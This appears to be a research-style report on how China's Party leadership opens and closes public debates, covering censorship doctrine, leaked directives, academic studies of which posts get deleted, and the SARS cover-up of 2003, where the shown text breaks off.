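# Precedents for leadership-opened public debates in China, from air pollution and public health to AI loss of control

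## How the Party opens and closes a public debate

The Chinese Communist Party supervises the press, broadcasters and large online platforms in mainland China, and its leaders describe that control as a condition of staying in power. They have nevertheless let the public argue at length about dangers that officials had earlier played down or ignored, including the SARS epidemic in 2003, unsafe food, urban smog and Covid-19. Since 2025 they have also done so with AI loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts outside effective human oversight (*shikong* in Chinese official texts). Each is a leadership-opened debate, meaning that public discussion of the problem widened after a top leader, a central body or a central Party outlet acknowledged it. Each time, journalists, scientists and ordinary users in China face the same practical question of what they may say about the danger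 and for how long.

No law sets out how the Party opens and closes a public debate. Party doctrine contains two ideas that are in tension, supervision by public opinion and guidance of public opinion, and much of what editors and censors do during an open debate follows from one or the other.

### Supervision and guidance

Supervision by public opinion (*yulun jiandu*) is the Party's term for media criticism of wrongdoing that is meant to serve the Party's goals. China Media Project (2016), a research group that started in Hong Kong, traces its history to April 1950, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, decided that newspapers should print criticism of officials without prior approval, with journalists and editors answering for it afterwards. In July 1954 the Central Committee withdrew that discretion and complained of the newspapers' "weak sense of party nature". The idea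 returned with the economic reforms of 1978, and in 1987 Zhao Ziyang, then premier, put the phrase into his report to the Party congress. Premier Zhu Rongji later interpreted it unusually liberally. Visiting *Focus*, a news magazine programme on state television, in October 1998, he asked whether "positive news" had to mean 99 percent positive, or whether 51 percent would be enough.

*Supervision by public opinion* (Bandurski, 2007) reports that journalists use the term "supervision by public opinion" as a stand-in for press freedom, while officials use it for state-controlled media exposing corruption and abuse of power, particularly at lower levels of the bureaucracy. President Jiang Zemin said in 1994 that such criticism should help the Party and government solve real problems and should protect unity and stability. Nan Zhenzhong, Xinhua's editor-in-chief, added in 2005 that it "cannot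 cover all matters", a line highlighted by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China in *Xinhua Editor's Discussion of "Public Opinion Supervision"* (2005).

Guidance of public opinion (*yulun daoxiang*) is the Party's term for steering what media and users say. It came out of a debate that the leadership lost control of. On 6 May 1989, with students protesting in Beijing, Zhao Ziyang told propaganda officials: "Open things up just a bit." Bandurski's *Guidance of Public Opinion* quotes an internal magazine of the Central Propaganda Department, the Party office that oversees the media, which later blamed this remark for the spread of sympathetic coverage and the growth of movements elsewhere. After the killings of 4 June, the department ordered the media to "uphold correct guidance". Under the doctrine that then developed, media must reject news that is not in the Party's interest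 and bring public opinion into line with the Party's where the two differ. In September 2017 regulators extended the duty of correct guidance to chat groups, covering both their users and the companies that run them.

That origin partly explains why the Party rarely leaves an opening unmanaged. The doctrine treats an unmanaged opening as the cause of the worst crisis the Party has faced since the reforms began, but it does not rule out openings. Under Hu Jintao, leader from 2002 to 2012, journalists spoke of officials "grabbing the megaphone", or actively setting the agenda while still using older methods such as directives. China Media Project calls this Control 2.0. An early official statement about a danger can be a way of taking control of the discussion.

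In February 2016 Xi Jinping declared that supervision by public opinion and positive propaganda "are unified", which removed most of the tension between the two ideas, at least on paper. Xiao Zhitao, a communications scholar, explained in a Party journal that media must correctly judge the "timing, intensity and effect" of their criticism. Applied to a debate opened by the leadership, this would govern when the debate may run and how intense it may get. The Party had already narrowed the scope for debate in 2013 with Document 9, a directive against liberal ideas, including "the West's idea of journalism".

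The present doctrine dates from 28 November 2025, when Xi addressed a Politburo study session on the online environment. *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025), the account by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he called for unified leadership by the Central Committee. He also wanted firmer guidance of platforms, "self-media" (news-carrying accounts run by individuals) and the agencies that manage online performers, so that all of them become "spreaders of positive energy". He said that Party-run media should lead by supplying good content, and that officials must have the courage to draw their swords against online "chaos". A remnant of supervision survives in his instruction that departments get better at using the internet to learn what the people want. On this account, complaint has value only as information for the government.

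### From a leader's remark to a permitted topic

The Party opens a public debate with words that lower officials can cite: a leader's remark, a central document, or the theme of a Politburo study session, at which an outside expert lectures and Xi then speaks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the choice of theme can signal the senior leadership's priorities. On 25 April 2025 the theme was AI, for the first time since 2018. Xi spoke mainly about winning superiority in the technology, but Georgetown University's translation of Xinhua's *Persist in Being Self-Reliant, Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications* (2025) points out that he also mentioned its risks and called for new laws and risk monitoring. In 2026 he spoke about loss of control.

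Xinhua publishes the authorised account, in both of these cases one day after the session. *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, and *Qiushi*, its theoretical journal, can then expand on it, and the heads of agencies explain how they are carrying it out. This can take more than a year. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published his article on the November 2025 session in *Qiushi* on 1 December 2026. *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026) provides a machine translation, in which Zhuang quotes Xi as telling the session that a Party which fails the test of the internet will fail the test of long-term rule. Xinhua's account from the previous year does not contain that sentence. Leaders' remarks come out in stages, and most editors cannot act on words they have not seen, so the useful date for an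 opening is the date of publication.

Among lower-level outlets, rank affects what journalists can publish. A former journalist at a Mongolian-language newspaper told Lingua Sinica, a China Media Project publication, that her kind of outlet could not write freely about politics because it had to translate from official Chinese sources. Propaganda offices treated Xinhua's reporters best and those from county outlets worst. A small newsroom, then, can print nothing beyond Xinhua's wording. Sometimes outlets must also carry Xinhua's text in full. On 27 October 2013 China Digital Times (2013), a US-based site that collects leaked censorship orders, published a Central Propaganda Department order requiring designated central, provincial and city media to do this with Xinhua's text on Chen Yongzhou, a newspaper reporter whom the authorities accused of taking bribes to publish false stories.

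Nobody announces that a topic is open, so editors, platform staff and scholars have to infer it from the words Xinhua has used, whether other people's articles stay online and whether they get a phone call. Backing from a government body helps. Sun's *Alliance and Tactics among Government, Media Organizations and Journalists* analyses one case of critical reporting and concludes that supervision by public opinion develops through strategic alliances between government bodies and media, in a system where central and local authorities have their own interests. A central ministry that wants a rule enforced may gain from an exposé of a county that breaks it, but the county will try to stop the story.

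Fewer newsrooms can now use such a chance. In *Supporting relevance*, Bandurski (2026) judges that domestic media have been cowed under Xi to a degree unprecedented in the reform era. An essay published on WeChat, China's main messaging service, went further. As summarised by China Media Project, it argued that the newspapers and magazines that had gained some room to report between the early 2000s and the early 2010s have since stopped reporting news altogether. Those newspapers supplied reporting for the SARS and smog debates, but a debate that opens in 2026 has to rely mostly on state media, scholars and individual accounts.

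### How a debate closes

The Central Propaganda Department instructs news outlets, and the CAC, which dates from 2014, deals with platforms. According to CSIS, the CAC is publicly a state agency, but within the Party it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Zhuang, who leads the CAC, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. Other offices have a say too, and The Diplomat's *Keeping a Lid on the News* (2010) already described several political bodies sharing control of online content.

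The Party usually opens and closes a debate through propaganda directives, which are instructions from propaganda or internet authorities on what outlets or platforms should publish, play down or delete. Many are mild. The order on street vending in 2020 was "Please do not hype further", and during the Henan floods of July 2021 authorities told outlets to "shift the focus of reporting to post-disaster recovery". VOA (2021), the US government's broadcaster, reported both. Neither order bans a subject. Reporters can still cover a flood by writing only about the clean-up, so a debate can close without any visible deletion.

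Harsher orders combine several measures. According to the text that China Digital Times (2014) published, the State Internet Information Office, the CAC's forerunner, ordered websites in January 2014 to immediately delete foreign reports on Chinese use of offshore tax havens, guard their comment sections and remove every attack on leaders or the political system. Websites also had to close the worst offenders' accounts and help other departments trace the account holders offline.

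Platforms do much of this work without a new order. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes what happened after an open microphone in September 2025 caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and lifespans of 150 years. Discussion on Chinese platforms jumped, and then censors suppressed it. One user reported that his joke about immortality appeared on the desktop version of WeChat but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague he had sent it to. Another user tried the phrase and got the same result. These are two people's reports, relayed by Law, a Hong Kong activist, but they fit the system he describes, in which software scans first and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. Law argues that heavy censorship also weakens the filters by leaving them few examples to learn from, so new slang and subjects get through for a while. A platform can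 also leave a post up but drop its key terms from search, so hardly anyone finds it.

Laws and enforcement campaigns press platforms to police content. In the Chinese commentary *Entering a New Stage of the "Intelligent Era"*, Fang Yu calls the Cybersecurity Law the main legal basis for the rules on online content. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised platforms' liability for failing to patrol their sites or to cooperate with regulators. Zhuang counts more than 60 special campaigns between 2021 and 2025, which removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts. Those totals cover every kind of "illegal and undesirable" material, so they can't be used to work out how much political speech was removed.

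The narrower campaigns are more informative. In Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the CAC reported 5.61 million removals. Its listed targets were AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, and harm to minors, not worry about AI in general. The Central Cyberspace Administration's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* campaign (2026) opened two months of action against "malicious hyping" of information about companies. This affects who can be blamed in a debate, because critics of a polluter or an AI developer now risk being accused of such hyping.

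The authorities also punish writers, often after deleting their work. Police detained the investigative journalist Liu Hu and his colleague Wu Yingjiao over an article that censors had already taken down, and released them on bail on 16 February 2026. Xu Peng, a blogger quoted by China Media Project, observed that few people had read the article before its removal and that the arrests made the case known "at home and abroad". Censors deleted his post too. People can also lose their accounts without being arrested. In October 2026 the Weibo page of the Taiwanese television host Kevin Tsai, which had 36 million followers, lost all its content after he attended a Taiwanese candidate's campaign event, according to Taiwanese press reports cited by Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026).

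### What leaked directives can prove

Directives are secret, so the date a debate closed often has to be taken from a leak. China Digital Times gathers the texts from various sources and checks them against official Chinese media reports to confirm that outlets followed them. It warns that the wording may be inexact because officials sometimes give the orders orally, and that the date it prints may be the date of the leak. Some orders come from local authorities.

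Comparing a leaked order with the coverage that follows is a useful but limited check. If every newspaper runs Xinhua's text the day after a leaked order to do so, the order is probably genuine, though many newspapers would have run the text anyway. An order to delete articles is easier to confirm because the articles disappear from the web. The evidence is strongest when the leak names the issuing office, coverage changes at the same moment, and a second source reports the same instruction.

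The absence of a leaked directive is much weaker evidence. In 2010 Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, described the Propaganda Department as issuing directives almost daily. At that pace it would have issued some 4,000 by late 2021, when VOA reported that China Digital Times had published hundreds. By this rough estimate, most directives never leak. Angeli Datt of Freedom House, a US group that monitors political rights, told VOA that the leaks help precisely "because so much censorship is unknown". Finding no directive against a topic shows even less in 2026 than it would have in 2010, because filters and legal liability now lead platforms to delete content before anyone instructs them, and newsrooms that no longer report have little to leak.

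### Three clocks and five questions

People who ask how long a Chinese debate lasted often mean different things. A film may vanish within days while newspapers continue to cover its subject for a decade. Durability, meaning how long discussion stays permitted, therefore needs three separate measures.

| Clock | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Item: a single film, article, post or account | When it appears | When users in mainland China can no longer open it where it appeared |
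| Window: the period of unusually free reporting and comment | When a top leader, central body or central Party outlet publicly acknowledges the problem | At the first known central act to restrict discussion |
| Topic: the problem itself, with its laws and data | At the same acknowledgement | When ordinary discussion of the problem is no longer possible, or the laws and published data that came with it disappear |

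The window is the hardest to time. If a directive leaked late or has not been found, the window looks longer than it was, so a measured window is better treated as a maximum. A county's order to its own newspaper or the arrest of one author does not end the window unless a central office is behind it. The topic clock may still be running, as it is for AI.

Five questions then allow a comparison between cases as different as an epidemic and a technology.

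- Who opened the debate, and on what date? A remark by the top leader gives editors more cover than a commentary in a Party newspaper.
- Whom could people blame? The boundary, meaning the line between what may be said on an open topic and what censors delete or police punish, often runs between levels of government, or between a company and the ministry that should have supervised it.
- What did censors remove? A deleted item may have crossed the boundary by its content. It may also have had collective-action potential, the likelihood that a post will help people gather or organise offline.
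- Whom did the authorities punish, and how? A lost account, a dismissal and a prison sentence deter other writers to very different degrees.
- What remained years later? Laws, air-quality readings, disease reports and the freedom to go on mentioning the subject can all outlast the people who first raised it.

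## What studies found about which criticism is deleted

Leaked directives rarely give reasons, so scholars have tried to infer the censors' rules from which posts disappear and which stay online. Much criticism stays up, and scholars disagree about why. Some argue that leaders want to read complaints because they expose bad local officials. Others argue that leaders tolerate complaints as long as people don't gather in the street. Still others argue that the Party allows complaints about public services to maintain its popularity, and censors only challenges to its right to rule. Some criticism may also survive without leaders intending it, because the companies that do most of the deleting lose users if they delete too much.

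### Counting deleted posts

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested two explanations of what censors delete. In the first, which they call state critique theory, censors remove posts that criticize the state, its leaders or its policies. In the second, the theory of collective-action potential, censors remove posts about events that could bring people together outside government control, including posts that support the government.

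The researchers' software copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could read them, and then checked repeatedly which had been deleted. The posts covered 85 topics, including food safety and pollution. From 3.67 million posts, the team drew a random sample of 127,283 for closer study. Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts. The team's ranking of how sensitive a topic was turned out to be a poor predictor of the deletion rate, which was 16 percent for the low-sensitivity topics, 17 percent for the middle group and 24 percent for the highest.

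The offline event being discussed mattered much more. The team found 87 bursts of online discussion and traced each to an event. They counted an event as having collective-action potential if it involved a protest or crowd outside the internet, concerned someone who had organised one before, or stirred the kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past. Two people sorted the events separately and agreed on 86 of the 87. For each burst, the team took the percentage of posts that censors deleted during it and subtracted the percentage deleted at other times. The difference averaged 27 points for events with collective-action potential, minus 1 for government policies and minus 4 for other news.

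The team also compared critical posts with supportive ones. Censors deleted about 80 percent of posts on each side after the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou over demolished housing. They deleted only about 10 percent on each side when the topic was the one-child policy, corruption policy or rising food prices. They left up a tirade calling the Yulin city government "shameless with greed", but took down a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on compensation.

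Two of the cases are close to the subject of the later sections. In January 2011 villagers in Jiangsu province gathered at a battery factory to demand answers about children with lead poisoning, and censors deleted many of the posts about the gathering. When the environment agency issued new rules on lead, censors deleted no more posts than usual. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Although posts about the salt had nothing to do with the government, censors removed them too, more often on local websites than on national ones.

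Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, because censors deleted both at a high rate regardless of events offline. The study did not cover short microblog posts, newspapers, self-censorship or the arrest of bloggers, and it missed any post that a website blocked before publication.

### An experiment with 1,200 posts

To study blocked posts, King, Pan and Roberts wrote their own. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), they opened accounts on social media sites across China, submitted texts with randomly assigned content and watched what happened to each. Random assignment rules out the possibility that posts about protests attract censors because of who writes them.

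Between April and July 2013, the team submitted 1,200 unique posts of 100 to 200 characters across 100 sites (three microblogging services and 97 of the top blogging sites). The posts included 400 about four events with collective-action potential, such as a village's protest over land taken for a golf course, and 600 about policies and other news. The remaining 200 tested two borderline cases. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or attacked the government made almost no difference, with estimated effects slightly above zero for six of the twelve main events and slightly below zero for the other six.

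King and colleagues also found that two-thirds of the sites held some posts for review before publication. Automated filters held 40 percent of the posts the researchers submitted, and 63 percent of those, or about a quarter of all submissions, were never published. The filters were inaccurate because they relied on keywords. They held back praise of the government's anti-corruption policy because it contained the word "corruption". Human censors then decided what to censor.

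Censorship did not clearly rise in two borderline cases. One was an online campaign against child abuse, in which users photographed themselves holding copies of one activist's protest sign, and the other was the annual democracy march in Hong Kong, outside the mainland. In December 2013, Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed-bun shop set off arguments about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. The team followed 82,280 posts about the visit and found that censors deleted 18 percent of those that criticised Xi and 14 percent of those that supported him, a difference within the margin of error.

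King and colleagues concluded that Chinese people could write what they liked about the state and its leaders as long as it had no connection to collective action. Nobody has found an official rule to that effect, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern may have emerged from the work of many censors without anyone designing it.

### Why a ruler might want complaints

Leaders who leave up harsh criticism they could delete may benefit from it. In 2013 King and colleagues cited Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, who argue that dictators without much oil or other natural wealth allow freer media to make their officials perform better. Peter Lorentzen, a political economist, modelled the argument formally in *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014). In King and colleagues' summary of the model, a regime balances openness against censorship to keep local corruption low without endangering itself.

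The argument starts with a ruler who cannot see what local officials are doing. Officials who take bribes or hide accidents do not report themselves, and their immediate superiors may have reasons to protect them. A journalist who exposes one of them gives the ruler information that the bureaucracy would not pass on. The ruler can then punish that official, and others behave better because they fear exposure. Citizens may also give the ruler credit for the punishment.

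But citizens read the same reports. From each one they learn more about how badly the country is run and how many other people have reason to be angry, and enough reports could persuade them that a revolt would succeed. So the ruler allows some reports and suppresses the rest. When discontent is already high, a report that would have been harmless in a calm year might set off protests. The ruler then risks more by allowing it but gains no more, and so allows fewer reports.

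A model much simpler than Lorentzen's shows how this works. Let *r* be the share of critical reports that the ruler permits, from 0 to 1, and let *d* be the level of discontent. Suppose the benefit from better-behaved officials is 2*r* − *r*², so each extra report adds less benefit than the one before, and the danger is *d* × *r*², so each extra report adds more danger. The ruler does best by permitting reports until the next one would add as much danger as benefit, which happens at *r* = 1/(1 + *d*). If discontent is 1, the ruler permits half of the reports. If it rises to 3, the ruler permits a quarter. The formulas are arbitrary, but the permitted share falls as discontent rises whenever benefits flatten out and discontent makes every report more dangerous.

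In the model, the ruler therefore gets little news of local failures when they are probably most common. The model is also hard to test. If researchers infer rising discontent from tighter censorship, no result could disprove the model. They need a separate measure of discontent, such as the number of protests.

Some evidence suggests that complaints carry useful information. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, analysed 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, then China's leading microblogging service. They found that posts discussing protests helped to predict particular protests, and that posts accusing named people of corruption predicted which of them prosecutors would later charge. Officials could therefore have learned something from reading the posts, but the findings don't prove that they used them, because corrupt officials may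 attract online accusations and prosecutors independently.

### Did officials ask for the criticism?

Chinese ministries often publish draft policies and invite comments. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with such consultations. The study had not separated invited criticism from the rest. If censors spare criticism that officials invited, their restraint is weak evidence of how they treat uninvited criticism. After reanalysing the study's aggregate data and examining censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky concluded that a "more conservative version" of the original thesis was warranted.

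These studies weakened the claim that criticism makes no difference to whether a post is deleted, though they didn't reject collective-action potential as a reason for deletion. This is probably the most important objection for leadership-opened debates, because a leader's acknowledgement of a problem works partly as an invitation to criticize. Censors may leave criticism of a polluting factory online because the leadership has asked for help in finding polluters, and may start deleting it once the leadership stops asking.

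In one example from 2014, King and colleagues collected 9,850 blog posts to show that censors tolerated talk of deep political reform, and found many uncensored posts in favour of multiparty competition. The posts followed three commentaries in *People's Daily* in August 2013 that attacked constitutionalism, the idea of limiting the Party's power by law. Because the Party's own newspaper had started the argument, the posts provide little evidence of how censors would have treated it if ordinary users had started it.

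Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, instead draws the boundary between criticism of government performance and challenges to the Party's right to lead. Shao gave about 60 media professionals descriptions of critical content and randomly varied the details to see which made censorship more likely. The professionals tended to tolerate complaints about poor public services and to block political challenges. Content that combined the two was far more likely to be censored than a complaint about performance alone. Shao argues that the Party wants popular support for its monopoly on power and would lose some of that support if it deleted every complaint about services.

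Shao's survey had only sixty respondents, and it measured what they said they would do. It also covered people who work in the media, while most of the King team's evidence covers user posts after publication. Editors could lose their jobs, and may well be stricter than the staff who delete posts on a blogging site. If both results are right, the same sentence about the Party's responsibility for a disaster could stay up in a blog comment but never be printed in a newspaper.

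### Companies that disobey, and protests that stay visible

The King team treated the censors' behaviour as a sign of what the government wants. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, doubts that the sign is so clear, because the government delegates censorship to private companies with their own interests. Using leaked documents from Sina Weibo, he found that the company disobeyed 16 percent of the government's directives, mainly because it worried about losing users by censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent.

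Such logs are hard to authenticate. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group, obtained a set from a former Weibo employee and described them in *The Business of Censorship* (2016). Each log, usually a couple of pages long, listed the censorship orders from a day or night shift. Sina told CPJ that it does not verify unofficial documents. The former employee said the logs covered most of the censorship department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014, according to China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*. If Miller is right, some posts on an open topic survive because a company ignored an order, and one platform can stay open longer than another. He measured this when Sina and Tencent were competing for the same microblog users, and a company without a close rival has less reason to take the risk.

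Qin and colleagues raise a different problem for the theory of collective-action potential. The theory predicts that censors will remove posts with calls to protest or strike first, but many posts about protests remained available. Their data included 382,000 posts that alluded to conflicts and as many as 2.5 million on mass events such as protests and strikes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese censors' looser social media grip 'may help flag threats'*. The team compared the posts with 545 protests. Many discussions of subjects such as corruption and pollution came with calls to protest or strike, according to MediaPost's summary of the paper, *China Loosens Social Media Censorship*.

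The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. If censors delete 80 percent of posts about a protest, as in the 2011 sample, a fifth stay up, which can mean millions of posts on a service with billions. The 2.5 million posts are only about one in 5,000 of the total, and a count of published posts does not show what share censors removed. Qin and colleagues do refute the stronger claim that censors nearly silenced discussion of protest. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found that Weibo had a sizeable effect on how protests and strikes spread between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. Leaders therefore had good reason to fear what a widely shared post could do. An early draft of the 2017 paper by Qin and colleagues describes the government as weighing threats to stability against the value of information from below,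 which is close to Lorentzen's model.

### Journalists, prominent users and everyone else

Counting posts can't show how newspapers get critical stories into print. Maria Repnikova, who studies political communication, interviewed journalists and officials about this for *Media Politics in China* (2017). Most of the critical journalists she describes work for successful commercial outlets, while others work for investigative units inside Party media or as freelancers. They share an interest with central officials in exposing local failures. They do not campaign against one-party rule, and they choose targets, wording and proposed remedies so that a story reads as help in governing.

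Journalists work within vague, changing limits. Officials endorse supervision by public opinion in general terms but decide case by case how much of it to accept. Journalists guess what is allowed, publish, and adjust when an order arrives. Repnikova sees improvisation on both sides, with officials always holding more power. On this account, journalists and officials work out the limits of an open topic as they go, and those limits can't be known from the first official statement. The limits also depend on journalists willing to test them, and few of those journalists remain.

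Directives from the period fit her view that officials prefer to manage coverage. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, studied 1,403 secret directives and found that the propaganda authorities banned fewer reports and guided more of them over time.

Margaret Roberts, one of the three authors of the deletion studies, turned to the effect on readers in her book *Censored* (2018). She distinguishes three mechanisms:

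- Fear deters people from writing or reading something because they expect punishment. It works only if they know about the threat, and a visible threat can also draw attention to the subject.
- Friction makes information slower or harder to find, for example by blocking a foreign website or removing a term from search. Many people give up without knowing that a censor was involved.
- Flooding fills people's feeds with other material, so that critical information has to compete for attention.

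Roberts argues that the state mostly reserves fear for journalists, activists and other prominent people, and uses friction and flooding on everyone else. Friction makes banned articles harder to reach. Anyone determined to read one can usually find it, but few people are that determined. This explains why some criticism is tolerated without assuming that leaders want to hear it. Evidence on flooding comes from King, Pan and Roberts, who studied social media posts that the government fabricates. They found that these posts avoid arguing with critics or discussing controversial issues, and that most of them cheer for China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. A flooded topic would remain legal and searchable while other subjects crowded it out.

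Gallagher and Miller (2021) provide some support for the division between prominent and ordinary users. In *Who not what*, they studied which users and posts social media companies report to the government. They found that content mattered less than researchers had commonly thought, and that control often focused on who was posting. If so, the police could contact a prominent user about a warning but not an ordinary user who posted the same one.

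### Measurements of platforms that have changed

Almost all of these numbers describe the Chinese internet between 2009 and 2017. In the 2013 study, Sina's blogs alone supplied 59 percent of the posts, and local forums supplied much of the rest. Cader writes in *Research on Chinese Social Media Censorship as Contemporary Archaeology* that most English-language work on Weibo censorship dates from the platform's peak, and he argues that research followed changes in how people used the platform and in the censors' techniques. The 27-point gap is therefore a finding about 2011, the 20-to-40-point effect about 2013, and the 16 percent rate of disobedience about Sina's rivalry with Tencent.

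Newer work focuses more on how censorship operates than on repeating those tests. Sun and Zhao (2022), in *Delegated Censorship*, founded an online political publication called *Global China*, tested different versions of its articles and interviewed officials about the results. They found that scrutiny depended on the timing, the target and the stage of publication. Generalising from one snapshot is therefore risky, since the same article may pass one month and fail the next. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examine an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company built and sold. In 2013 the filters were crude and people made the important decisions. If software now makes many of them, it may no longer distinguish an angry post about a policy from a post about a protest as those people did.

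Recent studies also look beyond deletion. Talgatova (2026) reviews research on authoritarian information control and describes how regimes produce, curate and steer information through state agencies, platforms and proxies. The King team's 2014 experiment recorded only whether a post was censored, so it would have counted a post that stayed online but reached almost nobody as uncensored. A repeat today would also have to look for such posts.

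### Predictions for a newly opened topic

None of these studies was designed to explain leadership-opened debates, but each has implications for how such a debate would develop. The table lists these implications so that they can be tested against cases.

| Account | What should happen after leaders open a topic | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective-action potential (King and colleagues) | Criticism of policies and leaders stays up; censors remove items about protests or protest organisers, including friendly ones | Censors remove criticism that has no link to any protest, organiser or nationalist campaign |
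| Strategic censorship (Lorentzen) | Reports on local officials multiply while the public is calm; the window narrows as discontent rises | The window narrows while discontent is falling, or stays wide while it rises |
| Invited criticism (Gueorguiev and Malesky) | Critics are safest while officials are asking for views; protection fades when the request ends | Censors treat criticism the same before, during and after the request |
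| Performance and political challenges (Shao) | People may blame agencies and companies for failures; censors block claims that one-party rule caused the problem | Political challenges survive, or performance complaints go as fast as political ones |
| Commercial platforms (Miller) | Platforms with close rivals leave more online and comply late | All platforms remove the same items at the same time |
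| Improvised limits (Repnikova) | Journalists find the boundary by testing it, with most success against local targets | The boundary is fixed and public from the first day |
| Fear, friction and flooding (Roberts) | Authorities punish a few prominent people; most users find the topic harder to find and other news easier | Authorities punish ordinary users widely, or the topic stays as visible as before |

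The explanations in several rows can all be right because they concern different things. Shao's account is mostly about which sentences stay online when a topic may remain open for decades, while Lorentzen's is about when open debate ends. The accounts conflict over an item that criticises the government harshly and reaches a very large audience but leads to no protest. King and colleagues would expect it to stay online, but the ruler in Lorentzen's model would delete it if discontent were high enough.

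The 2013 definition of collective-action potential requires a protest or crowd, a person with a record of organising one, or nationalism that has led to protests before. A large audience is not enough, because almost anything that millions of people care about could bring some of them into the street, and the theory would then fit every deletion and could never be wrong. A film or article that meets none of the three conditions and is still deleted is evidence against the theory, however many people had seen it.

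## SARS in 2003: from concealment to openness and back

The SARS epidemic is the first case for testing those predictions. SARS, or severe acute respiratory syndrome, is a form of pneumonia that first appeared in the southern province of Guangdong. The World Health Organization's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) lists 5,327 cases and 349 deaths in mainland China. The first patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 and the last on 3 June 2003. Officials concealed the epidemic's scale for most of that time. In April 2003 the leadership admitted the scale, removed two senior officials and let the press report on the epidemic. About two months later it began to silence the press again.

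### Five months of concealment

Doctors in Guangdong had noticed the disease by mid-December 2002. On 27 January 2003 an expert team sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret", and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available. Yanzhong Huang explains in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) that any outbreak of infectious disease was legally a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it authorised, announced it, so a doctor or reporter who spoke first risked prosecution. The secrecy marking also stopped Guangdong from warning other provinces and Hong Kong.

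The public learned of the outbreak by text message. "There is a fatal flu in Guangzhou" was sent 40 million times on 8 February and 45 million times two days later, according to *Southern Weekend* figures cited in Zeitlin's *SARS and the Chinese Media*. On 11 February provincial health officials admitted to 305 cases at a press conference. Hu Jintao then reportedly ordered that Guangdong's media be allowed to cover the disease, and for about a week they questioned the government's handling of it. The weekly *21st Century World Herald* gave the subject eight pages. The provincial propaganda bureau reimposed the ban on coverage on 23 February. This brief opening involved only one province and a reported order, with no public statement by a top leader, so it does not count as the start of the national window of openness.

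The National People's Congress, the legislature, opened on 5 March to install Hu as president and Wen Jiabao as premier, and the central government banned all negative news. When the World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first global warning on 15 March, the central propaganda authorities ordered the media not to report it. Beijing's city government hid the number of patients from both the Party leadership and the public. On 2 April Wen chaired a cabinet meeting that relied on a Ministry of Health briefing and declared SARS "already" under effective control.

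### Jiang Yanyong's letter and the reversal

The next day the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told the press that Beijing had seen 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at the city's No. 301 military hospital, knew from colleagues that this was false. He wrote to China Central Television and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster, but neither replied. The American magazine Time reported his signed statement on 8 April in *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003). Jiang wrote that another military hospital, No. 309, had admitted 60 SARS patients, of whom seven had died. He added that in March officials had forbidden hospitals to publicise what they knew, to preserve stability during the legislative session.

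By the end of the next day, the military had told him to stop talking to foreigners. Susan Jakes, the reporter who met him, recalled in an account quoted by China Digital Times that one hospital moved its SARS patients to a hotel while WHO inspectors visited, and another drove its patients around the city in ambulances. The inspectors nevertheless found his allegations "very credible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS*. WHO's expert in Beijing estimated that the city had 100 to 200 cases, when the official figure was 37.

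On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leaders, warned against covering up cases and demanded accurate reports. Hu admitted the cover-up to the Politburo that day, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2003*. On 20 April Gao Qiang, the vice health minister, announced new figures at a nationally televised news conference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*, less than an hour later Xinhua reported in three one-line notices that the Central Committee had removed Zhang Wenkang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, from their Party posts. They lost their government posts soon afterwards.

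| Official count | Beijing | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 cases, 3 deaths | |
| 8 April | 19 cases, 4 deaths | |
| Mid-April | 37 cases, 4 deaths | 1,457 cases |
| 20 April | 339 cases, 18 deaths | 1,814 cases, 79 deaths |
| 21 April | 448 cases | 1,959 cases, 86 deaths |
| 30 April | | 3,460 cases, 159 deaths |

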